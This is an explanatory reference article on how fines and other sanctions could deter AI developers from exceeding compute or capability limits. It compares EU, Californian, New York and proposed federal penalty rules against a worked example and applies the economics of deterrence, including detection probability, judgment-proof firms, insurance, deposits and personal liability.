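# Penalties for exceeding compute or capability limits on AI development

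## What counts as exceeding an AI limit?

A penalty for exceeding a limit on AI development is a fine or other sanction on a developer or state that trains an AI model with more computation, or builds a more capable one, than the rules allow. The idea comes from a wider debate about "pacing", or deliberately moderating how fast the most capable AI systems arrive. In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Many proposals followed, mostly about what to limit and how to check it, and much less about what should happen to a company that exceeds a limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of options that the forecasting group published that August, is fairly typical. It suggests that if penalties are harsh, whistleblowers might be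 enough to verify compliance, but it gives no figure for a harsh penalty.

Before anyone can set a figure, they need to know what the developer exceeded and in what unit to count the excess.

### Training compute

Developers train a model by exposing it to a large amount of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. (FLOP/s is a measure of a chip's speed, in operations per second.) *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy roughly 100,000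 such chips for a year, and longer in practice, because chips rarely reach their rated speed during training.

Regulators measure training compute because it roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows, and lower error tends to go with greater ability at tasks. Heim and Koessler also stress compute's practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets, and it rises with cost, so a rule based on it mostly does not affect small firms.

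Compute is still a crude proxy for risk. Some models that took a great deal of compute pose little danger, and some smaller ones may pose a lot. Training methods also keep improving, so the same capability takes less compute each year, and a limit fixed in FLOP gradually lets through more capable models. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, and generally shouldn't determine on its own what a developer must do about the risk. This matters for penalties because a developer whose harmless model exceeds a hard limit is fined, whereas under a filter it would only spend some money on unnecessary tests.

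A limit also has to specify which computation counts. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from data. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning and other methods. A recital of the EU's AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) suggests counting everything done before release to improve the model, including generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe that stage and later stages usually added about 1 per cent more compute, and at most about 14 per cent. But they also cite estimates that the later stages can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The choice can decide whether a developer has breached the limit. If the limit is 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP, and a developer uses 0.95 × 10^27 in pre-training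 and another 14 per cent of that afterwards, the total of 1.08 × 10^27 is over the limit, but pre-training alone is under it. The percentages are from 2024, before developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after pre-training, so the gap is probably wider now.

### Trigger thresholds and limits

The compute figures already in law are trigger thresholds. Developers may lawfully exceed them, but doing so brings extra duties. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26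 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first rule of this kind, used the same figure, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also describes SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill with a compute threshold, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed.

A developer that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in Europe can therefore be fined for failing to notify, test or report, but not for reaching that number. A compute limit, by contrast, is an amount of computation that a developer may not exceed, so the extra computation is itself the breach. A capability limit works the same way but applies to measured ability instead of computation, and it may allow a developer to go further once the developer meets certain conditions.

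As of December 2026, no binding limit on compute or capability is known to be in force. Current limits are either voluntary or still proposals. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own short waiting period, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only legislation would secure wide compliance. Such legislation looks difficult to pass in the United States. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

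A trigger and a limit can also work together. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, describes a design in which the government specifies the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and companies that pass that point face incentives to shift resources. A company could lawfully pass the point, but if the incentive were a penalty, it would apply to a company that did not shift its resources.

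### The limits proposed in 2026

IFP, a Washington think tank, complained in August that "pacing" is a vague term that could cover many different policies. Four months later, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* found many proposals but no agreement on what pacing would look like. Two attempts to sort these proposals are useful here.

The AI Futures Project offers four options, roughly in order of difficulty:

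- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research with published results. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- A rule that companies may use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, to do AI research.
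- A ceiling on risk, as independent assessors estimate it. The group's example is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, a level it calls enormously high by the standards of aviation.

The group would pick only one of the second and third. It also sorts pacing proposals more broadly by what they act on (such as compute, measured capability, assessed risk or the use of AI in research) and by whether they use a percentage, an absolute limit, a tax or subsidy, or a flat requirement.

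*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, November 2026) describes three types of limit. Input limits reduce the resources going into AI development, safety gates are standards a developer must meet before going further, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht thinks lasting pacing would need all three in sequence. Input limits are currently the most popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, though he thinks they also look fairly easy to game.

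The simplest input limit is a ceiling on the compute used in a single training run, as in the draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. A second kind caps the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research (work that makes models more capable). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) model a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027, with verified disclosures of how each company uses its chips. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They measure compute in GPU-hours (one hour of work by one AI chip), adjusted for chip quality, so a company could keep every training run small and still exceed the cap.

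The most prominent recent example of a capability limit comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wants the leading companies to agree on a perplexity score and not push models past it until safety monitoring has caught up. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. In Leicht's terms, this proposal is closest to a safety gate. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), a business site's summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that Pachocki named no first threshold and that the companies have no binding deal.

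The remaining kind of limit is a waiting period before developers may use a new model to help build the next one, which is a speed limit or close to one. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's own wait is 14 days and that Amodei wants 60 to 90 days in law. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is a much longer version. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes such a lag from a freeze, under which companies may not use any model above a chosen capability level for AI research. A freeze doesn't expire, and it is a capability limit on how companies use models. The post also describes a variant of the lag that allows newer models as long as they are no more capable than the old ones, which again requires someone to measure capability.

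### What an excess consists of

The breaches in this table are invented, to show what an enforcer would be counting under each kind of limit.

| Limit | Breach | Excess | What the rules must settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of at most 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | A run of 1.3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Which stages of training count |
| At most 15% of compute on capabilities research | 20% | 5 percentage points | Which work counts as capabilities research |
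| 60-day wait before use in AI research | Use from day 41 | 20 days | When training ended, and which uses count |
| Agreed capability score | A model past the score | Points on that scale | Which test, and what a point is worth |
| Assessed risk of at most 1% a month | An estimate of 1.5% | Half a percentage point | Whose estimate |

Compute is the easiest case because an enforcer can subtract the limit from the total used, so the fine can rise smoothly with the excess. The excess can be measured as an absolute amount or as a percentage of the limit. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, which means that an extra 3 × 10^26 FLOP should matter far more on top of 10^27 than on top of 10^28. This favours percentages, but they don't work for a pause, because a pause sets the limit at zero and an excess can't be expressed as a percentage of zero.

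Fines for exceeding a cap on the share of compute used for research are hard to set. Five percentage points is 5,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 but 50,000 in a fleet of a million, so a fine per point would charge both companies the same for very different amounts of research. A company could also raise its research allowance by buying more chips for its customers. Someone would have to classify the work too, and Larsen and Dean concede that capabilities research is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

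Days are as easy to count as FLOP if everyone agrees when the count began, but at present they might not. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's announcement, complains that only the company knows the dates behind its pause, and that the company itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work, which its 14-day rule exempts. An outside auditor could fix much of this. Days may also differ in value, since a model that greatly speeds up research gives its owner more in 20 days than a mediocre one does.

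Capability has no natural unit. Under30CEO gives perplexity scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. (Perplexity as textbooks define it can't fall below 1, so these figures must be on some other scale.) An enforcer could subtract one score from another, but there's no reason to think that a fall from 0.80 to 0.79 adds as much danger as a fall from 0.99 to 0.98, and Pachocki concedes that reasoning techniques can raise a model's ability without changing its score. A fine per hundredth of a point would look precise but might bear little relation to harm. Assessed risk has the same problem, and a company could dispute the assessors' judgement as well as the measurement. If the limit is a plain safety gate, which a developer either met before continuing or didn't, there may be no excess to measure when it is breached.

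### A running example

Compute is therefore the natural choice for a worked example. The figures here are this reference's own and not anyone's proposal. Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion is subject to a compute limit of 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP for any one training run, and it carries out a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, counted as the limit prescribes. The excess is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 30 per cent of the limit. If compute costs $1 billion per 10^27 FLOP, the excess cost the developer $300 million.

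The assumed price equals about 190 dollars for a week's use of Heim and Koessler's A100 chip at its rated speed, or a little over a dollar an hour. The 300 million figure would change in proportion to that price.

The excess alone is thirty times the EU's trigger threshold, but it is small relative to the growth of the field. Heim and Koessler put the rise in training compute at about fourfold a year, and at that rate compute grows 30 per cent in a little over two months. The developer paid 300 million dollars for the extra computation, or 0.6 per cent of its turnover, and could have gained a good deal more than that from it.

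## What do AI laws charge today, and has any fine been tied to compute?

No current AI law would fine the developer in the running example for its extra computation, because none sets a compute limit. Existing laws impose fines for other breaches, mostly failures to disclose, report or take precautions. Legislators have twice tried to tie such fines to compute. California's governor vetoed the first attempt, and New York's legislators dropped the second while still considering the bill.

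### Fines in force or enacted

The EU's AI Act has by far the highest maximum fine. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The provider must have intentionally or negligently broken its duties under the Act, withheld information, refused the Commission access to the model for an evaluation, or ignored a measure the Commission requested. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026, and no fine under Article 101 is known so far.

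If the developer in the running example offered its model in Europe and failed to notify the Commission, the maximum fine would be 3 per cent of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. The maximum would be the same if the model had used a tenth of the compute.

American maximums are far lower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and the state's Attorney General enforces it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. No fine under SB 53 is known either. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, but California and New York are the states where legislators tried compute-based fines and ended up with fixed sums.

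New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet paid a fine under it. The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the Attorney General sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These fines apply only to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million, counting their affiliates, and cover four failures:

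- not publishing or sending a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about the developer's own safety framework
- not reporting a safety incident
- not complying with that framework

SB 53 penalises essentially the same four. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can also impose a smaller fine of $1,000 a day on a developer that doesn't file a disclosure statement or doesn't correct false information in one. At that rate, the total would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

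A $1 million fine is about ten and a half minutes' revenue for a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion. Fines this small can still matter if the main purpose of a law is to make developers publish their safety plans, because outsiders can then criticise the plans and notice when a developer departs from them.

The fourth failure on the list is the closest either state comes to penalising a developer for exceeding a limit. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework that defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the precautions that go with them. If a developer's framework says it will not train a model past some level without certain safeguards, and it does so anyway, it has broken its framework and the Attorney General can sue. But the developer chooses that level and can change it. New York requires only that it publish a material change, with a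 justification, within 30 days. A developer could therefore revise its limit before exceeding it. If it didn't, the first fine still couldn't exceed $1 million.

### SB 1047's percentage of compute cost

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the first attempt to tie fines to compute. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms, write and follow a safety protocol, and be able to shut a model down fully. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the bill set no limit on compute.

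The maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for any later one. The court would have calculated that cost by multiplying the quantity of computing power by the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training. Using market prices prevents a developer that owns its chips, or rents them at a discount, from arguing for a lower fine on that ground, and spares the court from working out what the developer really paid.

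In the running example, the whole run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP costs $1.3 billion at the assumed price. SB 1047's formula would allow a fine of up to $130 million for a first violation and $390 million for any later one.

The percentage fine applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its safety tests without causing such harm or threat would have avoided the fine, though the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order compliance. This is a serious drawback to reusing the formula for a compute limit, because such a limit is meant to stop a developer before a dangerous model exists, when there may not yet be any harm.

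The formula also covered only developers. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to check customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. Those that failed to do so faced fixed maximums of $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. Another clause, useful for any large fine, required the court to hold affiliated companies liable as well if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability and that would frustrate recovery of the penalty.

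Newsom objected to the bill's general approach. His veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group, and SB 53 grew out of its report. SB 53 dropped the compute-based fine, and the committee describes it as a light-touch law, narrower than its predecessor and focused on transparency.

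### How New York went from percentages to fixed sums

New York's bill also began with a compute-based fine. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it that March, capped fines at 5 per cent of the total compute cost of all the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones. These rates are half of SB 1047's, but they applied to a broader base. The bill didn't require any harm to have occurred.

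If the example run produced the developer's only frontier model, the maximum penalties would be $65 million and $195 million. If the developer had already spent $2 billion on earlier frontier models, they would rise to $165 million and $495 million for the same conduct.

The developer would have supplied the figures. The bill defined compute cost by average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training", and required the developer to send the Attorney General an updated total each year with an independent audit of its compliance. A developer that reported a low total would have lowered its own maximum fine. Knowingly making a false statement would have been a further violation, but a developer could have chosen a low estimate without stating anything false.

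The bill that both houses passed no longer set fines as percentages. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, has fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. It also drops the yearly audit and the accompanying compute report. Neither version explains the changes, but they are consistent with each other, because a fine can't be based on reported compute cost if nobody has to report that cost. Legislators may have removed the report to lighten the burden on developers and then needed a new basis for the fine, or they may have decided on fixed sums first.

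The reasons for the second cut are clearer, starting with strong industry opposition to the bill. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary the blogger Zvi wrote after the vote, reports that the venture capital firm a16z had circulated a memo against it. The sponsors complained of "ferocious opposition" from lobbyists and venture capitalists in their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace almost the whole bill with text modelled on SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), adds that she reportedly preferred a flat $1 million. The compromise was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul signed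 the passed version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendment lowered the fines to those amounts.

The amendment also changed what the fines were for. The version Hochul signed prohibited a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the Attorney General seek a court order as well as a fine. The amended act dropped both provisions. Part of the fall in the maximum fine therefore reflects a milder law, since failing to publish a document is a lesser offence than releasing a dangerous model. Even so, for the developer in the running example, the maximum for a first violation fell from at least $65 million to $10 million and then to $1 million in about a year.

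Zvi had already criticised the $10 million and $30 million version of the bill because its fines did not grow with the damage. A developer that caused an incident costing billions would face the same maximum fine as one that caused no incident. He still supported the bill. He expected its main effect to come from transparency, and presumed that after a catastrophe the fines would be minor compared with the developer's other problems.

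### Charging for all the compute instead of the excess

SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill both based the fine on all the compute used in training. This was reasonable because they regulated carelessness, which involves no excess compute to measure, and a model's total cost roughly indicates how powerful it is and how much its developer can afford to pay. But the same formula has some strange effects under a compute limit.

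Let L be the limit, x the excess, p the price of compute and r the rate. The maximum fine is then r × p × (L + x), and the developer owes nothing if x is zero. With the running example's limit and price and a 10 per cent rate, a developer that exceeds the limit by a single operation can be fined up to $100 million. Each further operation adds only a tenth of its price to the maximum fine. The next table applies this formula to excesses of different sizes.

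| Excess over the limit | Cost of the excess compute | Maximum fine at 10% | Fine per dollar of excess | Maximum fine at 30% | Fine per dollar of excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $101 million | $10.10 | $303 million | $30.30 |
| 10% | $100 million | $110 million | $1.10 | $330 million | $3.30 |
| 30% | $300 million | $130 million | $0.43 | $390 million | $1.30 |
| 100% | $1 billion | $200 million | $0.20 | $600 million | $0.60 |

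Relative to the size of the breach, the fine is largest for a developer that slightly exceeds the limit, perhaps by accident. A developer that deliberately uses twice the limit pays only about twice as much as one that exceeds it by 1 per cent. The fine equals the cost of the excess when x = rL / (1 − r), or about 11 per cent over the limit at the lower rate and 43 per cent at the higher one. Beyond that point, the fine is less than the cost of the extra compute.

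So a developer would have a strong reason to stay well below the limit, which is probably good. But once it had crossed the limit, or decided to, it would have little reason to stop adding compute. The extra compute would cost only 10 per cent more than usual, and companies routinely accept larger price differences between cloud providers. Raising the rate to 30 per cent would make extra compute more expensive, but it would also triple the fine for a trivial breach. A rule could penalise large breaches heavily without ruinous fines for tiny ones only if it based the fine on the amount of compute above the limit, which neither bill did.

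The first RAISE bill would have been even weaker in this respect. Each extra dollar spent on compute would have added only 5 cents to the maximum fine for a first violation, and much of that fine could have been based on models the developer had lawfully trained years before.

### Turnover or compute cost

Article 101 bases fines on turnover instead. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) also proposes that governments fine developers a percentage of annual turnover if they fail to register their models. Turnover is a familiar base that appears in a company's accounts, and a fine based on it rises as the company grows.

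The two bases can give very different results. Suppose a start-up with a turnover of $100 million used investors' money to carry out the same $1.3 billion run. Three per cent of its turnover is $3 million, so the maximum under Article 101 would be the 15 million euros, while SB 1047's formula would still allow $130 million. For a conglomerate with a turnover of $300 billion, most of it from other businesses, Article 101 would allow $9 billion and SB 1047 the same $130 million. A compute-based fine is therefore better suited to a young company that spends heavily before it earns much than to a very rich one, which it would do little to deter.

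One proposal for UK legislation would cap the fine at the full estimated cost of training the largest model the company has ever trained, released or not. In the running example, the cap is $1.3 billion, which is ten times SB 1047's figure for a first violation and not far below the EU's. A regulator would set the fine within that cap according to how far the company had departed from the rules. This comes closer than either American bill to charging for the excess, though it leaves the actual amounts to the regulator's judgement. The proposal uses training cost instead of a fixed sum per FLOP because developers' use of compute is growing so fast that a fixed sum could soon produce enormous fines.

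A fine based on the cost of compute shrinks as compute gets cheaper. If prices halved, SB 1047's maximum for the same training run would fall from $130 million to $65 million, even though the model would be just as capable. Any fine based on compute is also small for specialised models, such as some biology tools, that need little compute but may still be dangerous.

### Bills in Congress

Two pending federal bills go further than the state laws. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying them, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The other laws and bills here set only maximum fines, whereas this minimum would prevent a court from reducing the fine to a token amount.

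A daily fine would put pressure on a developer that refuses to cooperate, because the total grows until it cooperates. It would suit a compute limit less well. If the fine were charged per day of training, a developer could halve its minimum fine by using twice as many chips for half as long, while using the same amount of compute.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Casar was still promoting it as a bill on 30 November. Unlike the state laws, the pause would set an actual limit, but the site's account mentions no penalty for breaking it. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before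 its current term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

Federal law could also weaken state AI laws. Common Dreams cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October that would override some of them. If Congress passed a similar bill, it could remove the California and New York fines without replacing them with larger ones.

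### Maximum fines in the running example

The table applies each rule to the running example, which was invented for this reference, and treats the run as a single violation. None of the rules would actually count the run as a violation, because none contains the example's limit. SB 1047 would also have required harm or an imminent threat.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | First violation | Later violation | Effect of a larger excess on the figure |
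|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million | $1 million | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | $1 million | $3 million | None |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Replaced | $10 million | $30 million | None |
| RAISE bill, as introduced | Dropped | $65 million* | $195 million* | Adds 5% or 15% of the extra compute's price |
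| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | $130 million | $390 million | Adds 10% or 30% of the extra compute's price |
| UK proposal | Not adopted | $1.3 billion† | $1.3 billion† | Adds the full price of the extra compute |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Pending | At least $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day | None, unless the violation lasts longer |

\* If this is the developer's only frontier model.
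† If this is the largest model the developer has trained.

The developer spent $300 million on the extra compute that exceeded the limit. Of the laws in the table that are in force or enacted, only Article 101 allows a larger fine. A first fine under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act would add at most a third of 1 per cent to the $300 million cost.

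## How large must a penalty be to deter a breach?

Whether a fine deters a developer depends on how much the developer expects to gain from the breach and how likely it thinks it is to get away with it. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its modern form. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to be better off than if they had used their time and resources in some other way. If an offence brings in Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing f, and the probability of conviction is p, the offender's expected utility (its average benefit over the possible outcomes) is

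p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value the offender places on a sum of money. A higher p or f makes the offence less attractive. For an offender that cares only about average returns, the expression reduces to Y − pf. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the research that followed Becker, write the gain as g and conclude that someone commits the offence only if g is greater than pf. To deter a breach, then, the fine must be greater than g / p.

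### The fine in the running example

The hypothetical developer in the running example spent $300 million on compute above the limit. Suppose it expects the better model to bring in an extra $2 billion after the cost of that compute. The table shows, for several detection probabilities, the fine needed to deter the breach and the largest gain at which a $1.5 billion fine would still deter it. The developer's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion if the compute limit had the same ceiling as Article 101 of the EU's AI Act.

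| Detection probability | Fine must exceed | Share of yearly turnover | Largest gain that $1.5 billion deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | 40% | $150 million |
| 25% | $8 billion | 16% | $375 million |
| 50% | $4 billion | 8% | $750 million |
| 90% | $2.2 billion | 4.4% | $1.35 billion |
| 100% | $2 billion | 4% | $1.5 billion |

The EU's ceiling is too low in every row. Even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum, it would come out $500 million ahead. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, it would be $1.25 billion ahead on average.

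Raising the chance of detection from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the necessary fine by $1.8 billion. Economists have often recommended larger fines and fewer inspections instead, because inspections use up resources while a fine only moves money from one party to another. As Polinsky and Shavell explain, a government can raise the fine, inspect less, and keep the expected fine the same. But this works only until the fine reaches a legal ceiling or the most an offender can pay. A regulator that can't charge more than $1.5 billion has to find most breaches, and even then it will deter only those with fairly modest gains.

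Polinsky and Shavell also mention research suggesting that very high penalties can make juries reluctant to convict and make offenders try harder to avoid detection. If doubling the fine from $4 billion to $8 billion cut the chance of detection from 50 to 25 per cent, the expected fine would still be $2 billion. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the probability of conviction mattered more than the severity of punishment, although he knew of no prominent theory that explained why.

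Delay weakens fines too. Suppose the developer pays four years after the breach and discounts future money at 10 per cent a year. A $4 billion fine then counts for only about $2.7 billion when the developer decides whether to start the run. At 50 per cent detection, the delayed fine would need to be about $5.9 billion to deter as much as a $4 billion fine paid immediately.

Becker's f is the money value of the whole punishment, so besides fines it would include lost government contracts or the cost of a court order to stop using the model. If the order came early enough, it could also reduce the gain from the breach. A regulator that could shut the model down within weeks might therefore need a much smaller fine than the table suggests.

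### Should the fine follow the gain or the harm?

The calculation so far covers only the penalty needed to stop the developer. In much of the economic literature, the aim is instead to make offenders pay for the harm they cause. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the best fine is h / p, where h is the harm. Someone whose gain exceeds the harm will then go ahead and pay, and in this model that is the right outcome because society as a whole is better off. Under this reasoning, a factory should pollute if moving its waste would cost it more than the pollution would cost everyone else.

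Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, shows that "punishment equal to damage" and "enough punishment to deter" are both special cases of a more general rule, under which the punishment should equal the net cost of lowering it just enough to produce one more crime. That cost can be higher or lower than the damage the crime does, because punishing and deterring people also have costs.

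A harm-based fine has one practical advantage, which is that the regulator doesn't need to know the offender's gain. For ordinary pollution, estimating the harm may well be easier. For a compute limit it is probably much harder. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the extra training creates a small chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and that detection is 50 per cent:

- If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the fine is $2 billion. The developer would breach the limit, because it needs to face more than $4 billion.
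- If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the fine is $20 billion, or 40 per cent of turnover.
- If the chance is 1 in 100, the fine is $200 billion, or four years' turnover.

Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so the fine could be almost any size. The gain is also uncertain, but investigators can at least estimate it from the company's revenue forecasts and internal plans.

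Letting a developer exceed a compute limit for a fee is also harder to justify than letting a factory pollute for one. Legislators who set a hard limit have presumably decided that runs above it aren't worth the risk. Some of those runs would be harmless, since compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a procedure for granting exemptions would deal with them better than a low fine. Polinsky and Shavell find that a government should tolerate some offences whose gains fall a little short of the harm, because the savings on enforcement outweigh the small net loss. This makes sense for parking violations, but much less sense if a single breach could cause a disaster.

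The best approach is therefore to set the fine high enough to remove the expected gain from a breach, with some margin for error, and to use harm mainly to decide where the limit should be.

### When the developer cannot pay

A developer is far harder to deter if it pays nothing for the breach itself and is liable only if a catastrophe follows, because it can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with assets of $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In another example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people. Such parties take on too many risky activities and, where they are liable for any harm they cause, take too little care.

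Suppose the developer in the running example is worth $500 billion, and its extra compute creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $500 million, a quarter of its gain. In practice the loss might be less, because the company's value would probably collapse in the same disaster, and in the worst cases there might be no court left to collect the money.

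A fine for exceeding the limit avoids much of this problem because the regulator can collect it before anyone is hurt, and it only has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection. But the regulator still couldn't collect $4 billion from a start-up with $100 million in turnover that has spent its investors' money on the training run. Shavell and others have suggested several remedies.

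Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay in advance for the risk of causing harm, because the premium would reflect the expected harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 in assets who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person's expected liability is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000.

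Insurance can also give people a reason to take precautions, if the insurer can check those precautions and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, insurance may make them less careful, because they have less to lose. Compute looks promising here because an insurer could measure it more easily than the quality of a company's safety work. But no insurer has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and none could pay out $10 trillion. The policy also shouldn't cover the fine itself, because the developer could then breach the limit and leave the insurer to pay.

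**Deposits.** A developer could instead post a deposit before training and forfeit it for exceeding the limit. In the running example, the deposit would have to be more than $4 billion if the chance of detection were 50 per cent. If the money could earn 5 percentage points more elsewhere, the deposit would cost the developer $200 million a year. But the regulator would already hold the money, so the developer couldn't spend it or move it to another company. Quick forfeiture would also avoid most of the discount that applies to a delayed penalty.

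The main drawback is that large deposits favour rich companies. Shavell studies a related rule that requires people to own a minimum amount of assets before taking part in a risky activity. The rule keeps out those who would take the least care, but it also keeps out some people whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best minimum in his model is less than the full harm the activity could cause. A deposit tied to the gain from a breach would already be far below the harm of a catastrophe, and regulators could require it only for runs that come close to the limit. A start-up that can raise $1.3 billion for a training run could perhaps raise a deposit too, though its investors would want to know more about its plans, and that scrutiny might be useful.

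**Personal liability.** An executive usually receives only a small part of what the company gains from a breach. One who owns 1 per cent of the developer would gain about $20 million, so with a 50 per cent chance of detection, a personal fine of just over $40 million would make the expected fine larger than the gain. This is a hundredth of the fine needed to deter the company. The law would have to stop the company from reimbursing the executive. Even then, some executives may care more about reaching a milestone first than about $20 million.

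Prison could deter people whom no fine would. Shavell lists it as a remedy for offenders who can't pay, but notes that it is costly to society. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a government should use prison only after it has raised the fine as far as possible. They also find that prison suits rules based on fault better than strict liability, because people will generally meet a clear standard if doing so avoids punishment, so few go to prison. A compute limit could be such a standard. Prosecutors would still have to prove who ordered the run that exceeded it and what that person knew, so the chance of punishing an executive might be well below the chance of fining the company.

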